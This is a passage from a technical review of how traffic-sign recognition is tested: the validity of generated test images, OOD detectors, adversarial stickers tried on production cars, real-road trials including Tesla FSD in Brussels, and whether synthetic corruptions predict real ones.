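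A real sign this worn would still be an 80 sign, and a map or the road authority could confirm it. A generated image doesn't show a real sign that anyone could look up, so the only evidence for its label is what people see in it.

### What people see in generated pictures

Riccio and Tonella tested five image generators on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects (ImageNet). DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations work inside a generative model, and DeepJanus redraws digits as adjustable outlines. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images per digit task, all starting from a 5. For ImageNet, four of the tools produced 20 each from pictures of pizzas. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online, showed each image to two of them, and dropped the images on which the two disagreed about validity.

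They also ran two automatic checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle, which on average accepted 84% of the pictures as valid and matched the human verdict 78% of the time. These averages hide variation that is visible in the results for house numbers.

| Generator (house numbers) | Valid by DAIV | Valid by SelfOracle | Valid by people | Label kept, among valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
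| DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |

SINVAD generated convincing images of house numbers, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5, so most of the "errors" it found came from the generator rather than the classifier. Feature Perturbations did better, possibly because, unlike SINVAD, it keeps the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training.

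DLFuzz adds only faint noise, which can hardly turn a 5 into another digit, so it is odd that half of its valid pictures lost their label. Some of this loss probably comes from the original photographs, which are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits. The same people's answers on the unaltered photographs would show how much of it does.

Label preservation was much better on the pizza images, at 83% or more for every tool. On the handwritten digits, it ranged from 54% to 99%.

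The later benchmark used newer generators and had 364 people check the pictures, again with two people per picture. It left out automatic checkers because they do not test whether a picture still matches its original label. For searches that began with large steps, the table shows how many misclassified pictures remained after each of the two human checks.

| Task and generator | Misclassified | Also valid | Also kept the label |
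|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, variational autoencoder | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| House numbers, GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| House numbers, diffusion model | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Pizza, variational autoencoder | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Pizza, GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| Pizza, diffusion model | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The diffusion model produced the most reported errors on house numbers and the fewest genuine ones. Making its initial steps ten times smaller reduced the reported errors from 95 to 66 but increased the genuine ones from 4 to 15. A tester who chose the step size by the number of reported errors would therefore have picked the worse setting.

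None of these tasks involved traffic signs, and no comparable study of generated signs seems to exist. House numbers are probably the closest substitute for speed limits, since both are small colour pictures in which one digit decides the class. Other signs may be more likely to keep their labels, because a little wear will not turn an octagonal stop sign into a triangular yield sign. Even among speed limits, many altered digits would produce a number that no sign shows. The share of generated signs that lose their label may therefore be smaller than 91%, but this is a guess.

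The closest evidence is a user study by Ma and colleagues, which included images from an earlier text-to-image attack called NDD. These images were meant to fool a detector without looking like signs to people, but 68% of participants took them for ordinary traffic signs. A detector that reports a sign in such an image agrees with most participants, so its answer is hard to call an error.

A proper study would not be difficult. Stallkamp and colleagues already had volunteers classify GTSRB pictures, and the same procedure would work for generated signs if the volunteers could also answer "unreadable" and "not a sign". They would only need to see a random sample. If they confirmed 32 errors in a sample of 100, the 95% interval for the share of genuine errors would run from about 23% to 42%, which is precise enough to correct a reported success rate.

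### How automatic checkers work

Both checkers in Riccio and Tonella's study use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder $E$ compresses a picture into a short code, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the picture from the code. Developers train it on the same pictures as the classifier, so it learns to rebuild those well and usually does worse on anything else. In its simplest form, the checker rejects a picture $x$ if

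$$\|x - D(E(x))\|^2 > \tau$$

SelfOracle sets the threshold $\tau$ from the training pictures alone. It fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to their reconstruction errors and sets $\tau$ so that the errors of only a chosen share of ordinary pictures, 0.01% in this study, would exceed it. DAIV's decoder outputs a probability for each pixel value instead of a single rebuilt picture, and DAIV rejects pictures that receive a low probability. To set its threshold, users need a second dataset that they regard as invalid, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and choose the value that best separates the two datasets.

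Most of the pictures were valid, so a checker that accepted everything would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the actual checker, averaged in the same way. Among the pictures on which both people agreed, SelfOracle rejected 136, of which people had judged 107 valid. It accepted 66 of the 95 that people had judged invalid.

DAIV did worst on the handwritten digits generated by DeepXplore. It rejected 65 of the 75 that people could read and accepted all 18 that they could not read. The original digits have a pure black background, which DeepXplore often turned grey. This change hardly affects how well people can read a digit, but it makes the image unlike the training data.

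This affects how to read an earlier, more alarming result from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021), which introduced DAIV and used it to check pictures from three generators on eight classifiers of digits. DAIV rejected 42% of the pictures on average, and every picture from one generator, DeepConcolic. No people judged the pictures, so the 42% is the share that the autoencoder scored as unlike its training data, and people might have been able to read many of the rejected pictures.

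Dola and colleagues also found that rejected pictures can make a test look more thorough. Some developers measure thoroughness by neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output passes a threshold for at least one test picture. In a small network of 52 neurons, a hundred accepted pictures from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, or 69%. Adding a hundred rejected ones raised this to 42 neurons, or 81%. The extra coverage is worthless if the added pictures are meaningless, but some of it may be a real gain if people can read them. Neuron coverage cannot distinguish these cases.

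### Why the checkers are circular for shifted signs

An out-of-distribution test needs signs that are unfamiliar to the classifier but that people can still read. A validity checker trained on the classifier's own training data rejects images because they are unfamiliar. If it is used to filter the test set, it removes the images the test needs, and the classifier then scores well on the rest.

The clearest example is DeepJanus, which drew house numbers in plain black and white, although the training photographs were in colour. The two checkers accepted at most 1% of its pictures, while people judged 61% valid. An autoencoder trained only on GTSRB might similarly reject a legible sign under snow, a Polish warning sign with its yellow background, or the new Austrian pictograms.

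The same checker would probably accept the 80 that has worn into a 30. GTSRB contains many pictures of 30 km/h signs, so the autoencoder can rebuild one easily, and it does not receive the picture's intended label. The checker can therefore accept mislabelled tests as well as reject valid ones.

Training the checker on more varied pictures does not clearly solve this. On ImageNet, both autoencoders had learned to rebuild so many textures and edges that they accepted every generated picture. But people agreed on ten of the SINVAD pictures, and judged four of those to show no real object. A checker trained on signs from all over the world might accept more foreign signs, but also more meaningless images made of familiar parts.

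Dola and colleagues went further and built the autoencoder into the search, so that it looks for pictures that both cause errors and resemble the training data. This gave 5.6 times as many accepted pictures on handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. The method is a sensible way to find errors close to the training data, but it is unsuited to testing generalisation because it pulls every picture back towards that data.

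Tests that start from a drawing of a known class, such as those by Sielemann and colleagues and by Maletzky and colleagues, avoid part of the problem because no generative model redraws the digits. People still need to check that the finished signs are readable.

### Pictures with no right answer

A company logo or a blank disc has no correct class among the 43 in GTSRB. Like DiffSign's posters, such images test OOD detection, so a success rate on them should never be averaged with errors on worn or foreign signs.

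Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, altered logos and blank signs to make "toxic signs", which a classifier that scored 98.5% on GTSRB took for traffic signs. They made 140 pictures from seven logos and aimed each picture at one chosen class. The classifier assigned the intended class to 85.7% of them. When they varied the brightness, angle and size at random, the success rate was 65.1%. The classifier's average confidence in the successful cases was 97.5%, far above the 0.6 that Edge-TSR requires before it locks a label.

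Unaltered logos were much less of a problem. Their labels changed from one view to the next and their average confidence was low, so a confidence threshold or a vote over frames would discard most of them. Plain coloured discs are more worrying because the classifier gave them high confidence without any search, although the label depended on angle and brightness. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that an attacker could not control which sign the system would report. That matters for attacks, but a wrong speed limit can be a problem even without an attacker.

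In another of their attacks, the correct label depends on the viewing angle. A sheet of tiny lenses shows one picture to the driver and another to the camera, which sees the sign from a different angle. If the camera records a clear 80 km/h sign, "80" is the correct label, even though the driver sees something harmless. Retraining would not help, because the classifier's label already matches the image it received.

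### Noise with the features of a stop sign

Many OOD detectors examine the features that a network computes just before its final answer. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, showed that a picture of random noise can have almost the same features as a sign. Starting from noise $x'$, they searched for a nearby picture $x_{\text{out}}$ that minimises

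$$\|f(x_{\text{out}}) - f(x_{\text{in}})\|^2$$

where $x_{\text{in}}$ is a real sign and $f$ here stands for the part of the network that computes the features. They did this for all 12,630 GTSRB test pictures, with a classifier that was more than 99% accurate. In most cases the average difference between the two lists of features was below 0.1% of the largest feature. The classifier then gives the noise nearly the same answer, with nearly the same confidence, as the stop sign it was matched to.

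This is possible because the network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 128 features, so many pictures must share the same features. In a network with a single linear layer $W$, one can add any pattern $\eta$ with $W\eta = 0$, since

$$W(x + \eta) = Wx$$

and the pattern can be strong enough to bury the sign completely.

A detector that uses only these features cannot separate the noise from the sign. A reconstruction check would decode the same features into something like the stop sign, which looks nothing like the noise, so the large reconstruction error would reveal the attack. Although this kind of check assesses shifted signs poorly, it is a good defence here, at least until an attacker includes the reconstruction error in the search.

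The result disproves any guarantee based on features alone, although no road will produce such noise by accident.

More recently, Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, used recognisable pictures of human and cartoon faces. They searched the latent codes of GANs trained on such faces for one that a GTSRB classifier would assign to a chosen sign class. They succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases on average when they had access to the classifier's weights, and in 62% to 92% when they had access only to its outputs and made up to 25,000 queries per picture.

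Hu and Pang then added OOD detectors and counted a success only if the face passed the detector and received the chosen class. ODIN, an established detector based on the classifier's confidence, accepted 95% of real signs in this test. The average success rate against ODIN was still at least 69% with access to the weights, but fell as low as 9.5% without that access. The tests used digital pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so printing, distance and a separate sign detector might stop many of these faces on a road.

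### How well current detectors reject non-signs

OOD detectors for signs look almost perfect on images that nobody has optimised to fool them. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* compares many of them on GTSRB. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random non-sign gets a higher outlier score than a random sign, so guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the share of ordinary signs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the non-signs.

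| Detector | AUROC | Ordinary signs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 98.96% | 3.04% |
| Ensemble of networks | 99.80% | 0.86% |
| Shape and colour rules alone | 86.16% | 93.76% |
| Rules and ensemble | 99.89% | 0.54% |
| Rules and ensemble, trained with examples of non-signs | 99.95% | 0.13% |

The rules alone are of little use, presumably because many non-signs break none of them, and a threshold that catches those non-signs also flags nearly everything else. Combined with an ensemble, the rules cut false alarms by more than a third.

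However, the non-signs in this test were mostly rooms, landscapes, plants, animals, everyday objects and random noise. The scores therefore show only that a detector can tell a road sign from something like a landscape, not that it would reject a sign whose class is missing from its list or accept a faded one whose class is present. The 27 kinds of sign that Stallkamp and colleagues left out of GTSRB would make a harder and more relevant test. Rules about colour could also repeat the circular problem, since a rule that ties warning signs to a white background would count against yellow Polish ones.

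*HALO* (2025), which introduces a training method for detectors that resist attack, used photographs of textures as the non-signs. Its AUROC was 99.75% on unaltered pictures. When a search altered the sign pictures slightly to make them look unfamiliar, its AUROC was still 98.32%, while that of an older method, Outlier Exposure, fell from 98.76% to 4.75%. The older detector ranked nearly every altered sign as stranger than a texture. The paper presents the textures as a stand-in for conditions such as fog, which is hard to accept because the system should still identify a sign in light fog, whereas a close-up of fabric has no right answer.

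There is little evidence from real roads. Mishra and colleagues show a frame in which Edge-TSR correctly labelled a large blue direction board of an unfamiliar type "unknown" with 91% confidence, but the same system labelled a decorative blue board "direction" with 89% confidence. A few selected frames are not enough to estimate a rejection rate, but they are closer to what a driver meets than landscapes and noise.

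### A checklist for a claimed failure

1. Does the picture have a right answer on the classifier's list? If not, the result concerns OOD detection, and the question is whether the system could have rejected the picture.
2. Who decided the right answer? A label copied from the starting picture is only an assumption. People should have named the class in the finished picture, at the size the classifier received.
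3. Could those people answer "unreadable" or "not a sign", and what did the researchers do when they disagreed?
4. How well did the same people do on unaltered pictures?
5. Did an automatic filter remove any pictures? If so, what was it trained on, and how many readable signs did it reject?
6. Does the success rate count every changed answer, or only those on valid pictures that kept their label?

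## Tests and road trials of systems in production cars

The dashboard of a production car shows the output of a whole system rather than the classifier's output for a single image. The system stores the classifier's outputs in memory and often also takes a speed limit from a map. A sticker that changes the classifier's output in most frames may therefore leave the dashboard unchanged, and the dashboard can show a wrong limit even when the classifier is correct.

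Carmakers rarely publish their networks, so outside testers can usually see only what the dashboard displays. They design adversarial stickers using public networks, then test whether the stickers also work on the car.

### Stickers against four car models

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four of these five cars in this way: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper does not identify the four. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, car 2 recognised stop signs and speed limits, and cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed limits, which makes five functions to test.

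Every sticker was meant to hide a sign so that the car would not report it. The team used three published methods: a version of Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) aimed at detectors, and two later methods abbreviated as SIB and FTE. They ran each method on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster RCNN. That gave six attacks on each of the five functions, or 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The team drove each car at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from about 50 m away, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

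| Method and the detector it was designed on | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Cars 2, 3 and 4, 25 mph | Transfer rate in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 | 18.9% |
| RP2, Faster RCNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 | 18.9% |
| SIB, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 | 46.1% |
| SIB, Faster RCNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 | 46.1% |
| FTE, both detectors | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 89.8% |

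In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect. They worked on six of the 90 drives (6.67%), while the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. All six successes were against car 2's stop sign function, which missed the sign on every drive with two of the six stickers. The reported rates were a poor guide to which method would work, since FTE had by far the highest rate and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but failed to hide a sign from any of these four cars.

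Errors in rebuilding the methods are an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three because none of the original teams had released code. On the networks that each method was designed for, the rebuilt versions hid signs at rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

The 6.67% and 51.6% figures are hard to compare directly because the former is based on whole drives and the latter on single frames. Wang and colleagues also tried the three methods on six public detectors. The stickers hid the stop sign in 39.1% of frames on average, but they estimated that the sign would have stayed hidden for a whole approach only 12.6% of the time. Much of the drop from 51.6% to 6.67% would therefore appear even if production networks were no more robust than academic ones.

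Three drives per combination is also very few. If all three succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 37%, and if all three fail, it could be as high as 63% (one-sided 95% limits). The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure is the market share of all five brands on the list, and the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

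### A memory that lasts until the car has passed the sign

Wang and colleagues investigated why it is so hard to hide a sign from a car. They stopped a car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one to three seconds, removed it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot where it had stood. Car 1 did not retain the sign, but the other three did, even after a full minute. They kept displaying a stop sign until they had passed its former position, or displayed the new speed limit on reaching it. Ordinary object tracking keeps an object for about three seconds at most, so these three cars seem to store a sign's type and location and clear the entry only once they have passed that location.

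Suppose an approach contains $k$ moments, each just long enough for the system to store a sign, and a hiding sticker works at each moment with probability $p$, independently of the others. The sign stays hidden only if the sticker works every time:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^k$$

A poster that imitates a sign where there is none needs a single success. If it works at each moment with probability $q$, then

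$$P_{\text{false}} = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

If each approach has ten independent moments, a sticker that works 90% of the time hides the sign at all ten on only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of approaches, while a poster that works 10% of the time produces at least one false sign on 65% of them.

The same arithmetic applies when nobody is attacking. If a classifier has a 30% chance of correctly reading a snow-covered sign at each of ten independent moments, the car gets at least one correct reading on 97% of approaches. This helps only if the failed readings come out as "no sign" and not as a different number. An advertisement with a 1% chance of being misread as a speed limit sign at each moment has almost a 10% chance of being misread at least once during the approach.

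Stickers do not work equally well at every distance. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues divide an approach of length $d$ into $n$ equal stretches and measure the share $f_i$ of frames in which the sticker hides the sign in stretch $i$. They estimate the success rate for the whole approach as

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the car and $t$ the time it needs to store a sign. The exponent is the number of such moments in each stretch.

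An attack can fail if it is weak over just one stretch of the approach. On the network it was designed for, the RP2 sticker hid a stop sign in practically every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8%, but its estimated success rate for a whole approach was 6.6%. That estimate averages over three speeds and twenty values of $t$, because the experiments show only that one second is long enough to store a sign. At 30 mph, the same measurements give about 15% if $t$ is one second and about 2% if it is half a second.

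Measuring success per approach to the sign instead of per frame can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the networks they were designed for, SIB's hiding sticker worked in about three times as many frames as its false sign, but the estimated success rates over a whole approach are 45.1% for the sticker and 87.6% for the false sign. On other networks they are 12.4% and 64.2%. Wang and colleagues did not show false signs to the four cars, so their low success rate covers only hiding attacks, which are harder against a system that remembers signs.

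Memory cannot fully explain the results on the roof, because car 1, which has no such memory, recognised the stop sign under all six attacks, while car 2, which has one, failed under two. Differences between the cars' networks must matter too, but nobody outside the companies can inspect those networks.

The slow speed of the test probably also helped the cars recognise the signs. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, a sticker that works 90% of the time would have to succeed about 22 times in a row on the roof, but about four times on a road. If each second is independent, the sticker's chance of hiding the sign would be about 10% on the roof and 66% on the road.

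### What changes when frames resemble one another

Neighbouring frames are not independent. They show the same print in the same sunlight to the same network, so if the sticker works in one frame it will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, the first moment settles all the others, and ten moments count as one. A simple way to describe the cases in between is to suppose that on a share $c$ of approaches all ten moments have the same outcome, and that on the rest they are independent. The chance of hiding the sign is then

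$$P_{\text{hide}} = c\,p + (1-c)\,p^k$$

| | Independent ($c = 0$) | Half and half ($c = 0.5$) | Identical ($c = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a sign, 90% per moment | 35% | 62% | 90% |
| Making a false sign appear, 10% per moment | 65% | 38% | 10% |

Correlation of this kind makes it easier for an attacker to hide a sign and harder to fake one. It also makes memory less useful for a snow-covered sign, because the snow is still there in the next frame. A car that cannot read the sign at 30 m may also fail to read it at 20 m, in which case the 97% in the example above is far too high.

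The results on the roof suggest that chance from one moment to the next played a small part, because all three drives had the same outcome in every one of the 30 combinations. This would be expected if the match between sticker and network decides the result, but surprising if most combinations had a success rate near 35% or 65%. The SysHA formula accounts for differences between distances but still multiplies the probabilities for each moment as if the moments were independent, so it may overstate how hard hiding attacks are.

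### Stickers that change the class, and the trial of 2019

For a sign classifier, the more relevant attack turns one sign into another, such as a stop sign into a 45 mph limit. Wang and colleagues did not test this on the cars, but they work out how a system's memory of earlier readings would affect it. If the system keeps its first reading, the result depends on the frames taken farthest from the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, the last frames before the sign determine which speed limit appears. A sticker that works only from far away would succeed in the first kind of car and fail in the second. Most papers report an attack success rate averaged over all distances, which does not show whether an attack would work in either kind of car.

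An older trial, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019), did aim to change the class assigned to a sign. The researchers worked at Harman International, a supplier of car electronics. They trained classifiers on the speed limit signs of GTSRB and searched for changes to the signs that would make the classifiers mistake one limit for another. They allowed only shades of grey, so that the changes would look like wear or sun damage, and varied the brightness and viewing angle at random during the search.

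Morgulis and colleagues knew neither the design nor the weights of the car's system and could see only its final output. They had expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer to it. In drive-by experiments, signs from this process fooled the car consistently, and they describe this as the first physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The result showed that such attacks can also work outside academic networks. It is weak evidence about cars sold today, because it concerns one system from a time when, by their account, most commercial systems could recognise only speed limits.

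### Distance and events on ordinary roads

In the European Union, a new car's speed assistance must pass the approval test in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958. The main requirements, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, are that the system has the correct limit for at least 90% of a 250-mile test on a variety of roads, and that it can show a new limit within two seconds of the car passing the sign.

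In 2026, the British vehicle safety organisation Thatcham Research compared this way of scoring with another. Its testers drove three cars for more than three weeks and just over 4,500 miles. They recorded the share of the distance over which the car displayed the correct limit, and whether it displayed the new limit each time the limit changed.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit | Ratio of the two error rates |
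|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 34% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | about 12% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | 17% |

All three cars exceeded the 90% accuracy by distance that the EU requires, but the MG was wrong at about one in four changes of limit. The two measures differ because an error that the car soon corrects covers little distance. For example, if the limit changes 20 times on a 100 km route, a car that misses five changes and corrects itself after 400 m each time is wrong for 2 km. It scores 98% by distance and 75% by changes of limit.

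More generally, let $L$ be the average distance between changes and $\ell$ the average distance for which an error lasts. If every error begins at a change, then

$$1 - A_{\text{distance}} = \big(1 - A_{\text{event}}\big)\,\frac{\ell}{L}$$

The last column of the table is therefore an estimate of $\ell/L$. An error in the MG lasted for about a third of an average stretch between changes, and one in the Tesla for about an eighth. The MG made more errors than the others and also took longer to recover from them. (If some errors began in the middle of a stretch, these fractions are too high.)

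Distance-based accuracy gives most weight to long stretches of road where the limit stays the same and the system has nothing new to recognise. Event-based accuracy more closely reflects sign classification and the errors that annoy drivers. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that people switch the function off because of such errors, and suggested a minimum event-based accuracy of 90%, which only the BMW would have met.

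Neither measure records the size of an error. When the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, whereas the BMW, which had the best score on both measures, made much larger errors. The cars also displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, which do not exist on British roads. Checking readings against a list of legal limits would have caught these. Some may have been correct readings, for example of a 5 mph sign at the entrance to a car park.

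Existing consumer ratings did not reflect the difference between the cars. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, the safety rating programme Euro NCAP had called the speed assistance of both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series "adequate", although the MG and the i5 were 16 points apart at changes of limit. Euro NCAP grouped the i5 with the 5 Series and did not test it separately. Euro NCAP's new procedure adds about 1,200 miles of road driving in at least three European countries, which should also test for the regional shifts that lowered accuracy on foreign datasets.

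### Tesla's supervised driving in Brussels

A driver can ignore a warning system that shows the wrong speed limit, but Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, controls the car's speed itself. The driver must still watch the road and remains responsible. The Belgian road safety group Johanna.be tested FSD in July 2026 and published the results in September (*Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse*, 2026). The group campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, so it is not neutral, but it has released video of some of the errors.

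Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* gives the fullest description of the method. The testers drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in dry weather. The test centred on 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit in the Brussels region, which the car drove 59 times in total. The testers had set the car to allow no excess over the speed limit and switched off a function that adapts the maximum speed to the situation.

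FSD exceeded the limit on 16 of the 29 stretches, or 55%. The highest speeds it reached on those stretches averaged 44 km/h. Several reports give this figure as its average speed, but its typical speed was lower. With only 29 stretches, the 95% interval for the 55% share is about 36% to 74%, assuming that the stretches are a fair sample of Brussels.

In many cases, the screen briefly showed the 30 km/h sign the car had just recognised. A few seconds later, without passing another sign, the car switched to 50 km/h as the limit in force and set its speed to match. The classifier had identified the sign correctly, but a later part of the system discarded or overrode its result. The wrong limit appeared on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches.

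Evidence from a second car supports this interpretation. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that the sign recognition in a Citroën C3 read every sign correctly on the same stretches and always showed 30. So a camera could read the signs, and a conventional system could follow them.

It is unclear why the Tesla switched from the 30 limit to 50. An outdated map might have supplied the 50, or the software might have applied the zone entry sign to only one street and dropped the limit at the next corner. More training pictures of Belgian signs would not help in either case.

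In the same test, FSD exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 5 of 12 residential zones. It did not show the correct 30 km/h limit on any of six cycle streets, and it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists there, which Belgian law forbids. Classifying the cycle street sign correctly would not have been enough, because the system also needs information about what the sign requires of a driver. Johanna.be also found the car generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists.

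Tesla did not respond to questions from Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which gave FSD its first European approval, said it would consider the findings as part of its monitoring. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD a learning system that adapts over time. The ministry's own officials had been more critical in a June opinion, which said that the software had repeatedly struggled to interpret road signs, lane markings and level crossings in tests (The Brussels Times, *Self-driving Teslas approved for Flemish roads despite safety concerns*).

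Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that on 3 November the RDW approved a cut in the maximum excess over the speed limit that drivers can set, from 50% to 10%. This would not correct the errors in Brussels, where the setting was already zero. If the system has the limit as 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, it will still allow 50 km/h.

### Why the classifier is only one suspect

The limit on a dashboard depends on at least three inputs. Write $c_1, \dots, c_t$ for the classifier's answers up to time $t$, $m_t$ for the limit in the map at the car's position, and $r_t$ for everything else that decides whether a sign applies, such as the time of day, the lane and the type of vehicle. The displayed limit is

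$$s_t = g(c_1, \dots, c_t,\; m_t,\; r_t)$$

where $g$ stands for the memory and the rules that combine the inputs. The value of $s_t$ can be wrong even if every $c_i$ is right.

School zones are one case where $r_t$ matters. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that during 100 days with a Tesla on Australian roads, limits that apply only at certain times caused trouble. Even if a classifier reads the number on such a sign correctly, the system must also read the hours and check the time.

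Thatcham's results mix several causes. Al-Ani said that the Tesla struggled in the countryside because its map data was poorer there, and that LED speed limit signs were a problem. The poorer map data is a fault in $m_t$. The problem with LED signs may well lie with the camera or the classifier, though a memory that keeps the previous limit could produce the same display. The headline claim that cars fail to read signs 25% of the time is therefore wrong, because the figure applies to only one of the three cars and counts all wrong displays, whatever their cause.

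A car's speed is even weaker evidence of how its classifier read a sign. In *Article 39*, a page of documents supporting its application for European approval, Tesla asked for permission to let FSD exceed the detected limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. A car that does this has read the sign correctly but drives faster than the limit. Johanna.be's settings were meant to rule this out, but a video of a speeding Tesla with unknown settings shows nothing about its classifier.

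Maps can also hide a classifier's errors. On a road whose limit has not changed for years, a car with a good map can show the right number without reading any signs. A high score on such roads is therefore poor evidence that the classifier generalises, and its errors would show only where the map is out of date, for example at roadworks. The test on the parking roof avoided this problem because Wang and colleagues had put up the signs that afternoon, so no map could have contained them.

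To find out why a car displays the wrong limit, testers would need to record the picture of the sign, the classifier's answer, the limit in the map and the limit on the display at every change of limit. These records would show whether the classifier misread a legible picture or the rest of the system displayed the wrong limit after a correct reading. Manufacturers could collect all four. Outsiders normally get only the displayed limit, but Johanna.be could go further because the Tesla's screen also showed the sign the car had just read.

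## Whether passing one test predicts passing another

Road trials are slow, so developers rely heavily on artificial tests to choose between classifiers. This works only if the classifiers that do better on the artificial tests also do better on real signs that differ from the training data. Researchers have checked this by comparing many networks' scores on both kinds of test, and by training networks on artificial pictures and testing them on real ones.

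### Computed weather and real weather

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on synthetic changes, including noise, simulated weather and adversarial pixel changes, and on natural shifts, such as neighbouring video frames and household objects in unusual positions. They measured effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on changed images beyond what its accuracy on ordinary images predicts. Networks that had gained effective robustness on the synthetic changes often showed little or none on the natural shifts. None of the natural shifts was a change of weather, so the result does not settle whether robustness to simulated snow predicts robustness to real snow. The networks are also all older than CLIP.

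Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared computed and real weather. They tested segmentation networks, which assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or traffic sign. All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes. One test applied the 15 corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich, at the middle strength, to Cityscapes pictures. The other used ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. For each class, they divided the overlap between the predicted and correct areas by the total area the two covered, then averaged the results over the classes to get the score.

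| Computed corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, and that researchers don't need to photograph shifted scenes. The average supports the first claim reasonably well, but the second is too strong, because a carmaker would learn very little from synthetic fog about which network copes best with real fog.

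The weak result for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The weak result for fog matters more, because sign tests often use computed fog. Like Mammen and colleagues' fog, this computed fog ignores distance, which may be why it predicts so poorly. Computed frost, a half-transparent picture of ice laid over the scene, predicted performance in real fog much better than computed fog did, so a tester who chose the corruption by its name would have chosen the worse predictor. But 15 corruptions and four real conditions make 60 possible pairs, and some will match well by chance.

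Results on two tests can also be highly correlated even when networks lose much more accuracy on one than on the other. If every network lost 10 points in computed snow and 40 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect. A developer could use the computed test to pick the best network, but not to show that it is good enough for winter.

Some of the agreement probably comes from general quality, because a better network tends to score higher on everything. The partial correlation removes this influence. Let $r_{SN}$ be the correlation between the synthetic and natural scores, and $r_{SC}$ and $r_{NC}$ their correlations with the score on ordinary pictures. Then

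$$r_{SN\cdot C} = \frac{r_{SN} - r_{SC}\,r_{NC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{NC}^2)}}$$

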